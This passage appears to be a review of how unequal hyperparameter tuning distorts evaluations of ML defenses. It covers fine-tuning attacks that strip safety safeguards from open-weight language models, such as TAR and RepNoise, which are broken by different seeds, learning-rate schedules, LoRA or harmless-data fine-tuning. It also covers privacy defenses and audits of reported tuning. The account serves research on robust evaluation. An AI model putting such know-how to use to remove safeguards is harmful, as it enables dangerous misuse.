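An attacker can run an attack with several random seeds and keep the best result, so the seed is one more setting to search over. An evaluation that runs each attack only once can easily make a defense look robust when a few more tries would break it.

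TAR's developers revised *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in February 2025. They confirmed that the outcome depends on the order of the data, and explained that their test attacks had used only orders that also occurred in TAR's training. The revised paper reports three runs with different seeds for each of 26 attacks, and now claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps rather than thousands. But it still averages the three runs, whereas an attacker would keep the most successful one.

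A narrower claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a burglary safe rating. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

### Training code, schedule and test format

RepNoise's attack code was also faulty because it trained the model to predict every token in an example, including the meaningless ones that pad short examples to a standard length. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used training library and trained only on the answers. With the same learning rates and data as before, the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. About three quarters of the original test questions had also appeared in the data used for RepNoise's training and for the attacks. When Qi and colleagues used separate data for RepNoise's training, the attacks and the test,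 the two models again did not differ significantly.

The fault that made RepNoise, the new defense, look strong was similar to one that Musgrave and colleagues had found in an implementation of the contrastive loss. The earlier fault had made a baseline look weak.

The standard library also made attacks on TAR more consistent. Qi and colleagues then studied why some of those attacks failed and chose a different learning-rate schedule to avoid the problem. With the new schedule, the attack restored most of the hazardous knowledge in every run. It used the same number of steps as the original attacks and almost exactly the same amount of computation, so the improvement came from the schedule.

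One version of TAR failed without any attack. It scored no better than guessing when the questions were in the standard test format, but above 45% when the same questions were in the model's usual chat format and a grader read the whole answer. This is a weakness in the measurement, and more attack tuning would not have revealed it. An updated version fixed the problem but damaged the model in other ways. It often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 5%, compared with 74% for the original model.

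These results may partly explain why RepNoise did so well in its own paper and so badly as a baseline in Huang and colleagues' evaluation. They don't test the claim that TAR is better than older methods, because Qi and colleagues didn't attack those methods. TAR may still make attacks harder, since some attack settings often fail against it. But if an attacker can succeed by changing the schedule or repeating the run a few times, the extra work is small.

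### What an average over 28 attacks hides

The first version of the TAR paper used 28 attacks and gave the average score across them as its main result. After an attack, the model with TAR scored an average of 31.3% on the biology questions. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and one protected by the older method RMU scored 57.7%.

Of the 28 attacks, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biology texts and differed only in settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Two attacks used LoRA, and both largely defeated TAR. The developers reported this, but those two attacks accounted for only 7% of the weight in the average.

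Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and the other two restore it to 70%. The average is then 31%, close to the published figure. If the evaluators added another 28 minor variations that all failed, the average would fall to 29.5% and the defense would appear slightly safer. An attacker who chose either of the two successful attacks would still reach 70% accuracy.

The average would be a sensible measure if attackers picked their settings at random from this list. It could also help estimate how often ordinary users would remove a safeguard by accident, but evaluators would then need to group similar attacks so that twenty versions of one idea didn't count as twenty pieces of evidence. For a deliberate attacker, the strongest attack matters most. Tuning raises the strongest result but may hardly change the average, so reporting only the average can hide the effect of a better-tuned attack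 even when the evaluation included one.

### The same attack for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses, including Booster and Vaccine, to each of four open-weight models. They then fine-tuned every defended model with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured the harmfulness of the model's answers to 1,000 new prompts. They attacked the undefended models in the same way.

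In all 72 runs, the StrongREJECT score was higher at the end of training than at release. It rose by 0.372 on average, and the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

An increase since release is a fairly easy condition to meet, because the score might rise a little even with a good defense. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The differences between the defenses had also nearly disappeared, so a ranking based on a shorter attack would have been of little use on this model.

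In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model, so the attack didn't need to be unusually long to cause most of the damage. It might have needed even less training with other settings, since all 21 measurements in a run shared a learning-rate schedule designed for three full passes.

An attacker usually wants a model that is useful as well as harmful. Zloczower and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy, from 0 to 1, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows four of their results at the highest learning rate.

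| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed in both respects, since the attacked model became more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make a model useless if someone trains it on harmful data. The attacked Zephyr model lost some capability but gave very harmful answers.

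VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily, was the exception. On Zephyr, the defended model's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But before the attack, this model was already much less capable than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 against 0.664). StrongREJECT scores depend on how useful an answer is, so a damaged model can get a low score without being well protected. The results don't show how much of VAA's success came from protection rather than damage.

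Longer training did not always make the attack stronger. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped to about the level of guessing on four-option questions. A sensible attacker would have stopped earlier, so the final score understates the danger in such runs. The number of training steps therefore needs tuning like any other setting.

Each run used only one seed. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that repeat runs might have found more harmful models, perhaps even for VAA on Zephyr. Chance variation between seeds is very unlikely to have produced an average increase of 0.372 over 72 runs, though the smallest increases could be noise. Training was also limited to three passes through the data, and a defense that holds for three might fail after ten.

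Zloczower and colleagues also tuned the defenses unequally. For four of them, including Vaccine and VAA, they searched for settings that combined low harmfulness with good capability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last version saved before an automatic rule stopped the training. They also adapted one of the four tuned defenses from a different task. Their results therefore can't show which of the six defenses is best, and better settings might have helped Booster in particular. But poor settings probably don't fully explain Booster's failure, because Hossain and colleagues' tuned versions also failed against a strong attack.

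### More tuning or a new attack

A defense may fail a re-test because researchers gave a known attack more trials or because they invented a new attack. Either result refutes a claim that the defense resists every attacker in scope. Only a failure caused by extra trials shows that the original evaluators tuned their attacks too little, because they could have run those trials themselves but could not have tuned an attack that nobody had thought of yet.

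One test for telling the two apart is whether someone who knew nothing about how the defense works would have found the successful attack by searching over settings in common use at the time. New seeds and longer training clearly pass this test. The padding fault in the RepNoise code is better described as a programming error, although trying a standard training library would have revealed it.

The new learning-rate schedule that Qi and colleagues used against TAR is a borderline case between an adaptive attack and better tuning. It was adaptive because they designed it after studying how TAR made attacks fail. But the learning-rate schedule is an ordinary hyperparameter that TAR's developers had already varied in their own tests, and the schedule that worked is common in language-model training. A broader sweep could have found it without special insight, so it seems fair to count this result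 as evidence of too little tuning.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is more relevant to how RepNoise works than to tuning. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples made the model answer many harmful questions again. The RepNoise paper had claimed that the method resists training on harmful data, so this attack lay outside its claim. The result suggests that RepNoise had hidden harmful knowledge without removing it, because the harmless examples could not have retaught it.

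In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of 12 defenses against malicious prompts with attacks adapted to each one. Their success came from new attack designs as well as extra search, so it doesn't measure how much unequal tuning had inflated the original claims.

The boundary also changes over time. An attack that was new in 2024 is a known attack in 2026, so a defense evaluation that omits it now is insufficient. But its absence from a 2023 paper is not evidence of poor tuning, even if the defense no longer works.

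### Settings that only make the attack fail

A weak attack causes a further problem if developers use it to tune their defense. Let S(h) be the success rate of one fixed attack against a defense with settings h, and let V(h) be the success rate of the strongest attack that an attacker could run. Then

S(h) = V(h) − g(h)

where g(h) is the amount by which the fixed attack falls short. Developers who look for the lowest S(h) may find a small V(h), which is real protection, or only a large g(h).

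Suppose V and g vary independently between settings and are roughly normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 percentage points. S then has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 20 settings will look about 9.3 points better than an average one. By the same reliability formula that separates quality from luck, 9/25 of that gain, about 3.4 points, is a real improvement. The other 6 points come from making the fixed attack less effective. Unlike luck, this error can persist when the evaluation is repeated on fresh data, because the same attack will keep failing for the same reason.

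In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in adversarial training. They trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 categories. During each run, they used a 10-step attack to choose the version of the network with the best robust accuracy. They then tested that version with AutoAttack, the stronger set of four attacks.

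Two networks had identical settings but different seeds. One had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under the 10-step attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the other had 28.7% and 10.4%. Anyone who chose between them using the 10-step attack would have picked the one that was about half as robust under AutoAttack.

The reason was gradient masking. The 10-step attack uses the gradient to decide how to alter an image. In the second network, the loss changed so irregularly with small changes to the image that the gradient did not reliably show which alterations would fool the network. Such alterations still existed, and an attack in AutoAttack that tries random changes without using the gradient reduced the network's accuracy to 12.2%. An attack with less information about the network should not normally do better than one with more, so such a result suggests that the gradient-based attack has failed.

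Gradient masking was much more common with some hyperparameters than with others. Li and colleagues trained ten networks with each combination and called a network unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under the 10-step attack than under the random one. TRADES has a setting, β, for how much robustness counts in training relative to ordinary accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks were unstable with β = 1, whatever the batch size. With β = 3, all ten were unstable for batches of 128 images, seven for batches of 256 and none for batches of 512. With β = 6, no more than one was unstable at any batch size.

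Developers might reasonably try all of these values in a sweep. The next table shows the results they would get if they lowered the learning rate during training, as is usual. Each figure is an average over three networks.

| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 10-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
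| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Under the 10-step attack, the three values of β look almost equally robust. Developers who relied on that attack would probably choose β = 1, because it gives the best accuracy on unaltered images, and end up with a network that AutoAttack defeats on about 95% of images. Li and colleagues used the 10-step attack only to choose among versions of a network within each run, not to choose β.

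The problem depends on the dataset, and on CIFAR-10 only one of 18 networks was unstable at a batch size of 256. The small advantage that Pang and colleagues found for TRADES is therefore probably real, especially since they measured it with AutoAttack.

TAR carries a similar risk because its training directly rewards a model for making simulated attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that under an earlier training objective, the model learned to disrupt attacks only briefly, after which they proceeded normally. The developers replaced that objective, but Qi and colleagues suspect that the released model still relies on making the attacker's training unstable, which would explain why a different schedule defeated it.

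TAR's developers also compared training with and without simulations of an attack that had broken an earlier version. Without that attack in training, the model's average accuracy on the hazardous questions was 50.2% after the 28 test attacks, and 63.9% after a longer version of the added attack. With it, these figures fell to 31.3% and 24.7%. One attack out of 28 could account for little more than one point of the 19-point drop in the average, so the benefit clearly extended to other attacks. But the developers had used some of the 28 attacks to find and repair weaknesses in TAR, so its success against them is weaker evidence about attacks they had not tried.

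## Experiments that retune attack and defense together

A stronger attack can show that a defended model is vulnerable, but not whether the same defense would have held with better settings. Retuning only the defense can produce settings that work against one attack and fail against the next. A study that retunes both can separate three explanations for a disappointing result: the idea behind the defense is weak, its settings were poor, or the first attack was too weak to reveal the problem.

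Let S(h, a) be the success rate of an attack with settings a against a defense with settings h. Against an attacker who tunes, the best the defense can do is

min_h max_a S(h, a)

If this value is high, no setting in the search space makes the defense work, and the idea is probably flawed. If it is low but a tuned attack beats the defense at its published settings, those settings were poor. If the published attack fails where a tuned one succeeds against the same settings, the first evaluation was too easy. The full calculation requires a new search for attacks for every defense setting tried, so researchers usually take shortcuts.

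### Five privacy defenses and a tuned baseline

Aerni and colleagues applied most of this design to five defenses against membership inference, which they rebuilt for CIFAR-10 images. HAMP trains a model to be less confident and randomizes the confidence scores the model outputs. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a threshold. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each image, only the models that were not trained on it. DFKD trains the final model only on synthetic images. The fifth defense learns image features without labels, and the study tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

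The baseline was DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient before adding noise. Earlier evaluations had used versions with less than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues added newer training techniques and reduced the noise until accuracy reached 88% and then 91%.

Reducing the noise gives up the formal guarantee. Differential privacy limits the ratio of an attacker's correct identifications to false alarms to roughly e^ε, and earlier evaluations typically used an ε of 8 or less. The 88% baseline has an ε of about 3,558, which guarantees nothing in practice. Using so little noise seems fair, since the five rivals offer no guarantee either, and it lets readers compare the methods at similar accuracy.

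The study also measured leakage differently. The usual measure is the share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other records. This averages over the whole dataset, so it can be low even when some records leak badly. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defense" that reveals whether one person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. Its score improves as the dataset grows, although that person never gets any privacy. In a test with 20,000 undefended models, the standard attack identified about 4% of CIFAR-10 training images overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

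Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much compute, so the researchers planted 500 canaries, which are records, such as mislabeled images, designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural ones. They trained 64 models per defense, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data, and measured how accurately an attack identified which canaries each model was trained on. They also adapted the attack to HAMP and to the self-supervised models, where they expected the standard attack to miss most of the leakage.

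| Method | Accuracy | Leakage, usual evaluation | Leakage, new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
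| No defense | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Both leakage columns come from the researchers' own experiments with the same defense settings. The usual evaluation understated the five defenses' leakage by a factor of roughly ten, with a range from 7 to 56. Under the new evaluation, none of them came close to DP-SGD at similar accuracy.

### How much of the change came from tuning

The better baseline alone outperformed three of the five defenses. Even under the usual evaluation, DP-SGD leaked 0.7% at 88% accuracy, less than any other defense. HAMP leaked three times as much at the same accuracy, and RelaxLoss and both self-supervised models also leaked more at about 88%.

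A better baseline alone was not enough to evaluate DFKD and SELENA. Under the usual evaluation, DFKD leaked 1.3% with 92.4% accuracy, while the high-accuracy DP-SGD baseline leaked 2.2% with 91.1% accuracy. A researcher who improved the baseline but kept the usual evaluation would have concluded that DFKD was both more private and more accurate. The new measure reversed the privacy ranking, with 72.2% leakage for DFKD and 9.5% for DP-SGD. SELENA leaked the most under the usual evaluation but was also the most accurate defense, so neither SELENA nor DP-SGD was better on both privacy and accuracy.

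Ordinary attack tuning explains little of the tenfold increase in leakage. Both columns used the standard attack on RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, so the whole increase for these defenses came from measuring the most exposed records. For MoCo, adapting the attack raised leakage on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and switching to canaries raised it to 65.0%. The adapted attack also had access to the model's internals, so the first increase partly reflects a more powerful attacker. For HAMP, the adapted attack almost tripled leakage on ordinary images and added more than ten percentage points on canaries.

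The researchers also searched for effective canaries. SELENA leaked 13.8% on images with wrong labels. After studying how the defense worked, they tried mislabeled images that had a duplicate in the data, and leakage rose to 52.7%. Such cases can occur in practice, since CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with conflicting labels. For DP-SGD, they tried three kinds of canary from earlier work and reported the highest leakage. Someone who studied DP-SGD as closely might find a canary that leaks more, although leakage would have to rise about tenfold to match HAMP's.

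The defenses didn't get equal tuning either. Aerni and colleagues retuned HAMP and RelaxLoss for the best privacy at 88% accuracy or more, and searched stronger settings for HAMP than its inventors had proposed. For RelaxLoss, they took the highest loss threshold that met the accuracy target, and for DP-SGD they minimized ε. Neither rule uses attack results, so neither could favor settings that only made one attack fail. But they left SELENA at its published settings and didn't search for more private versions of DFKD or the self-supervised models. So SELENA and DFKD weren't tuned to give up four points of accuracy for more privacy, as DP-SGD was.

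SELENA is also an exception to the general result. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, its leakage on canaries jumped to 63.2%. SELENA leaked 52.7% and was about a point more accurate. Both leakage figures are too high for sensitive data, as the researchers say, but DP-SGD's advantage evidently ends at around 91% accuracy on this dataset, the only one the study used.

### Follow-up work on the privacy results

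Later studies have questioned parts of the measurement. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, agree that evaluations should focus on the most vulnerable records, but they show that common methods exaggerate leakage. To learn how a model behaves with and without a given record, researchers train many models on random samples from one fixed dataset. These samples overlap, so the models vary less than models trained on fresh data would. If each sample contains N of the N₊ available records, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by the factor

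f = 1 − N/N₊

When half the records are used, as is common, f is 0.5. If all the variance came from the choice of data, the apparent separation between "seen" and "unseen" would grow by a factor of 1/√0.5, or 1.41. An attack that really ranks a member above a non-member 70% of the time would then appear to do so 77% of the time.

An earlier check suggests this bias is small in Aerni and colleagues' experiments. They compared models that shared all their training images except the test records with models each trained on a new random half of the dataset. The attack worked almost equally well on both groups. If overlap made a large difference, the first group should have looked much more vulnerable. But the check doesn't cover every defense, and the bias could be weaker for DP-SGD, whose added noise doesn't depend on overlap.

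Jälkö and colleagues also criticize using one decision threshold for all records. The threshold may give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on average but a much higher rate for some records and a much lower one for others, which can distort comparisons between defenses. Aerni and colleagues pooled their canaries under one threshold, so this problem may affect small differences in their table, such as the one between RelaxLoss and DFKD, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

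The model with no defense may also be a weak baseline. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) applied the same standard attack to ordinary CIFAR-10 models. They then retrained the models with more varied image alterations, a little dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and twice the weight decay. Developers commonly use these to improve accuracy. Leakage fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. By the usual measure, this "undefended" model would be competitive with several of the five defenses, and it would be more accurate than any of them. The experiment used different networks and training runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Jebreel and colleagues also did not measure leakage on canaries, so the most exposed records might still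 leak badly.

They also found that which records an attack identifies depends heavily on chance. Across twelve repeats with new seeds, a very strict version of the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in every repeat. Researchers who look for the most exposed records in a single run may therefore pick the wrong ones, which is another reason to plant canaries.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) gives the DP-SGD result limited support. It found that four membership attacks did little better than guessing against several differentially private training methods, even with an ε of 8. But it averages attack success over records, and an ε of 8 means much more noise than the tuned baseline uses.

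### Tuned attacks on 21 language models

TamperBench is the most systematic study of this kind for language models. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended models released by other researchers. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth manipulates the model's internal representation of the input without changing the weights. The researchers ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, or 320 trials per model. For the ninth attack, they used a single published configuration because one run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. This lack of tuning may partly explain why the attack was fairly weak against the larger models.

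For each attack, the researchers chose the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can pick attacks that ruin the model. In one case, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell from 59% to 18%, which would have made it of little use to an attacker. The limit is approximate because the test had only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points, and chance alone can shift the score by about two points.

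The worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the released defenses made little difference. For example, the worst case was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 for the same model without a defense. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

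These results are lower bounds on the danger. The search optimized only for harmfulness, and the researchers applied the capability limit afterwards, so some of the 40 trials went to models they later discarded. A search that considered both from the start might have found stronger attacks.

### Defenses at their default settings

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. They mostly used the default settings from the original papers, then attacked the resulting 21 models with the full set of sweeps. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD hardly helped. On two of the three models, the average score under the harmful attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

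This comparison is biased against the defense, whereas those in most defense papers favor it. Each attack was tuned with 40 tries at finding good settings for a particular model, while the defense was run with one group of settings that other people had chosen for other models. The test can therefore show that a published recipe doesn't protect these models, but not that the underlying method is unable to protect them.

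The results for CTRL show how much this can matter. CTRL rewrites the training data to make a model's safe behavior more durable. On the two Llama models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to 8%, which would make the defense useless even if it stopped every attack. But when the researchers trained a model on the same mix of data without CTRL's rewriting step, accuracy was even lower, at 3%. The drop is therefore evidence against this training recipe, but little evidence for or against rewriting the data. The researchers suggest changing the training settings or the data.

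A programming error in a rebuilt defense could produce the same bias, so the researchers tested their versions separately. Their version of Booster reduced the score after one attack on an older model, Llama-2-7B, from 0.18 to 0.03, which suggests that the code works. RSN-Tune, which is meant to protect models during harmless fine-tuning, showed no benefit in their tests even when they ran its inventors' code, so an error in the rebuilt version probably doesn't explain its poor result.

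Testing a defense at its default settings can be justified because many users would run the published recipe unchanged. Letting the attacker search last is also realistic, since developers of an open-weight model must fix its settings before release and attackers can tune afterwards. But careful developers would still tune a defense for their own model before releasing it, and a test at default settings doesn't measure what they could achieve.

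### Tuning the defense as well

Hossain and colleagues then tuned two of the defenses, Booster and TAR-V, on the same three models. TAR-V is a simplified TAR whose simulated attacker takes one training step instead of 64. They also added a weakened attack, because the inventors of several defenses had weaker attackers in mind. This attack was limited to 64 training steps and to data that was only 2% harmful, while the strong attack could run for up to 1,024 steps.

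First, the researchers ran 40 trials of the weakened attack on each undefended model and kept the most successful settings. Next, they ran 30 trials of each defense. In each trial, they trained a defended model, attacked it with the settings from the first step, and recorded the StrongREJECT score. They kept the defense settings with the lowest score. Finally, they retuned both the weakened and the strong attack on the model trained with those settings.

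Holding the attack fixed in the second stage avoids running a new attack search for each of the 30 defense trials. Any protection that remains after the final sweep is not specific to that one attack.

| Defense and model | Weakened attack, default defense | Weakened attack, tuned defense | Strong attack, default or tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
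| TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

Under the weakened attack, Booster's failure on Qwen3-8B was mostly due to poor settings. A critic who tested only the default settings would have dismissed a defense that could nearly stop this attack. On Llama-3-8B, the same number of tuning trials brought a much smaller improvement, so the benefit of tuning on one model does not reliably predict its benefit on another.

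In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned defense also reduced general capability less than the default did, even though the search had not selected for capability. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 points to 8. These smaller losses make it unlikely that the tuned defenses scored well merely because they had broken the model.

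Under the strong attack, neither defense gave any visible protection at either setting. Elsewhere in the study, undefended Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.81 and 0.83 after the same type of fine-tuning. Tuning probably made so little difference because nearly every setting scores about the same under this attack, so extra trials can barely improve the result.

How much tuning matters therefore depends on the threat. If a company runs the fine-tuning and can limit its length and screen the data, tuning Booster may determine whether it works. But attackers who have the weights and can train for as long as they like can defeat the tuned version about as easily as the default. A paper can still be right to claim resistance only to a limited attack, as Qi and colleagues' example of a safe rated for 15 minutes suggests, but readers need to know the limit.

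The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is incomplete because the researchers never tuned a defense against the strong attack. Settings that resist 64 steps of mostly harmless data may differ from those that best resist a long attack, and 30 trials cover only a small part of a space with twelve hyperparameters. The experiment shows that tuning against a weak attack doesn't protect against a strong one, at least for these two defenses, but it doesn't establish the lowest score Booster could reach under the strong attack. The researchers also didn't test an attack of intermediate strength, so nobody knows how strong an attack must be before the benefit of tuning disappears.

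Tuning still matters against some strong attacks. In the privacy experiments, leakage under the strongest attacks the researchers tried was 2.7% with some DP-SGD settings and 63.2% with others. Those attackers could study the finished model but couldn't change how it had been trained, and adding more noise during training reduced what they could find. Booster's settings can't limit an attacker this way, because further training can undo whatever the defense did to the weights.

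## Audits of what papers report about tuning

Repeating an evaluation takes a lot of computing time, so the experiments described so far cover only a small share of published comparisons. Audits take less computing time and cover more papers. Auditors read a set of papers, and often the accompanying code, and record what each paper reports about tuning. Other researchers check whether a method still outperforms the alternatives when people other than its inventors run it.

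### Disclosure in fault-prediction papers

Fault-prediction models try to find the parts of a program likely to contain bugs. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, examined 56 papers that used deep learning for this task, all from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. The table shows how many disclosed each kind of information, either in the paper or in its code.

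| Information about tuning | For the proposed model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 73% | 22% |
| Ranges of values searched | 25% | 6% |
| Best settings found | 7% | 0% |

The first row is the most informative, because papers were more than three times as likely to mention tuning their own model as tuning the baselines. The last row mostly reflects poor documentation in general, since no paper gave the best settings for its baselines and only four gave them for the proposed model.

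The percentages for the proposed model are shares of all 56 papers (41, 14 and 4 papers). For the baselines, Mukhtar and colleagues report only that 78% of papers had no information on tuning and 94% had no search ranges. If these are also shares of 56, they correspond to 44 and 53 papers, with the percentages rounded down. They fit equally well as 28 and 34 of the 36 papers with accessible code. In either case, at most about a dozen papers reported anything about tuning the baselines, and no more than three gave search ranges.

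The shared code rarely filled these gaps. Of the 36 accessible repositories, 35 contained code for the proposed model, nine for the baselines and five for the tuning itself. Some authors reported a grid search but shared code with only one fixed group of settings. Those settings may have performed best in a real search, or may just be the last ones the authors tried.

Mukhtar and colleagues say they cannot know whether the authors tuned their baselines. Tuning several deep learning models can take days or weeks, and they find it surprising that anyone would do this work and not mention it. They suspect that some authors tuned their own model extensively and the baselines much less. Authors may also have copied baseline scores from earlier papers, in which case someone else did any tuning, possibly for a different test.

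A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Let t be the share of papers whose authors tuned the baselines, and d the share of those papers that mention it. The audit measures only the product,

t · d ≈ 0.22

Only 22% of authors reported tuning the baselines, so the share who tuned them could be anywhere from 22%, if everyone who did so reported it, to 100%. One could estimate the reporting rate from the proposed models. If nearly all authors tuned their own model, about 73% of them mentioned it. The same rate for baselines would mean that 30% of authors tuned them. But authors have less reason to describe work on other people's methods, and if they were half as likely to mention it, the share would be 60%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that readers cannot check most of these comparisons, but much weaker evidence that the comparisons are unfair.

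Researchers who mention tuning may still have done it badly. These figures also describe only one branch of software engineering, so they can't be applied to safety defenses. Pang and colleagues' list of settings for 21 adversarial training methods is more relevant, but it records the values researchers used, not how hard they searched for them.

### Default settings in a fairness study

Code can sometimes show that tuning was missing when a paper doesn't mention it. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code for Friedler and colleagues' well-known comparison of methods for making classifiers fairer. Some of these methods change the training data and others adjust a trained model's predictions, so both kinds need an underlying classifier. The code tuned the fairness methods but ran the underlying classifiers with their default settings. It also chose the fairness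 methods' settings by their scores on the test data.

It isn't obvious which side this favored, because a badly tuned classifier makes a poor baseline but also handicaps every fairness method built on it. Schelter and colleagues were more concerned about instability. Friedler and colleagues had found that fairness and accuracy varied a lot with how they split the data into training and test sets. Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce those exact results, but they saw similar variation with default settings, and their experiments suggest that a lack of tuning was often the cause. Poor tuning can therefore add noise to a comparison as well as bias.

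### Recommender systems tested by other researchers

Recommender systems suggest products, films or articles to users. By the late 2010s, most new recommendation methods used deep learning, and their inventors reported steady progress. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 of these deep learning methods from leading conferences. They asked authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days for an answer, and reproduced seven.

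They then compared these seven deep learning methods with simple older methods, giving each simple method 35 tuning trials on each dataset. The deep learning methods kept the best settings their inventors had reported, which is reasonable because the data, code and evaluation procedure were the same as in the original papers. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

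One of the six was CMN, a neural network from 2018. Its paper reported the best settings for CMN but not how its inventors had tuned the baselines. The next table shows how often each method's top five recommendations included an item that the researchers had hidden from it.

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |
| ItemKNN, tuned | 81.2% | 69.7% | 38.2% |
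| RP³β, tuned | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Most popular items | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |

ItemKNN recommends items similar to those a user already liked. It measures the similarity of items i and j as

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i lists which users interacted with item i. The hyperparameter h reduces the similarity of items that few people have used, since they may look alike by accident. The CMN paper included ItemKNN as a baseline but left out h, and reported that CMN beat it on every measure. With h and the other settings tuned, ItemKNN came out slightly ahead on two of the three datasets by the measure in the table.

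The other two rows are evidence of a different problem, a poor choice of baselines. The CMN paper left out the list of most popular items, which needs no tuning and won easily on Epinions. The study as a whole added new baselines as well as tuning them, and it doesn't show how much of the lost progress was due to missing baselines and how much to poor tuning. The seven reproducible papers may also differ from the eleven that could not be reproduced.

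In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019) found the same pattern in a larger sample, where simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, showed that a researcher could report any of seven recent deep learning models as the best available method by comparing it with baselines that were not carefully tuned. This shows that unequal tuning can change which method appears best, but not how often unequal tuning happens. According to Berling and Svahn (2025), the same paper found that only a minority of published papers document their tuning.

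### Why a method does worse in other people's tests

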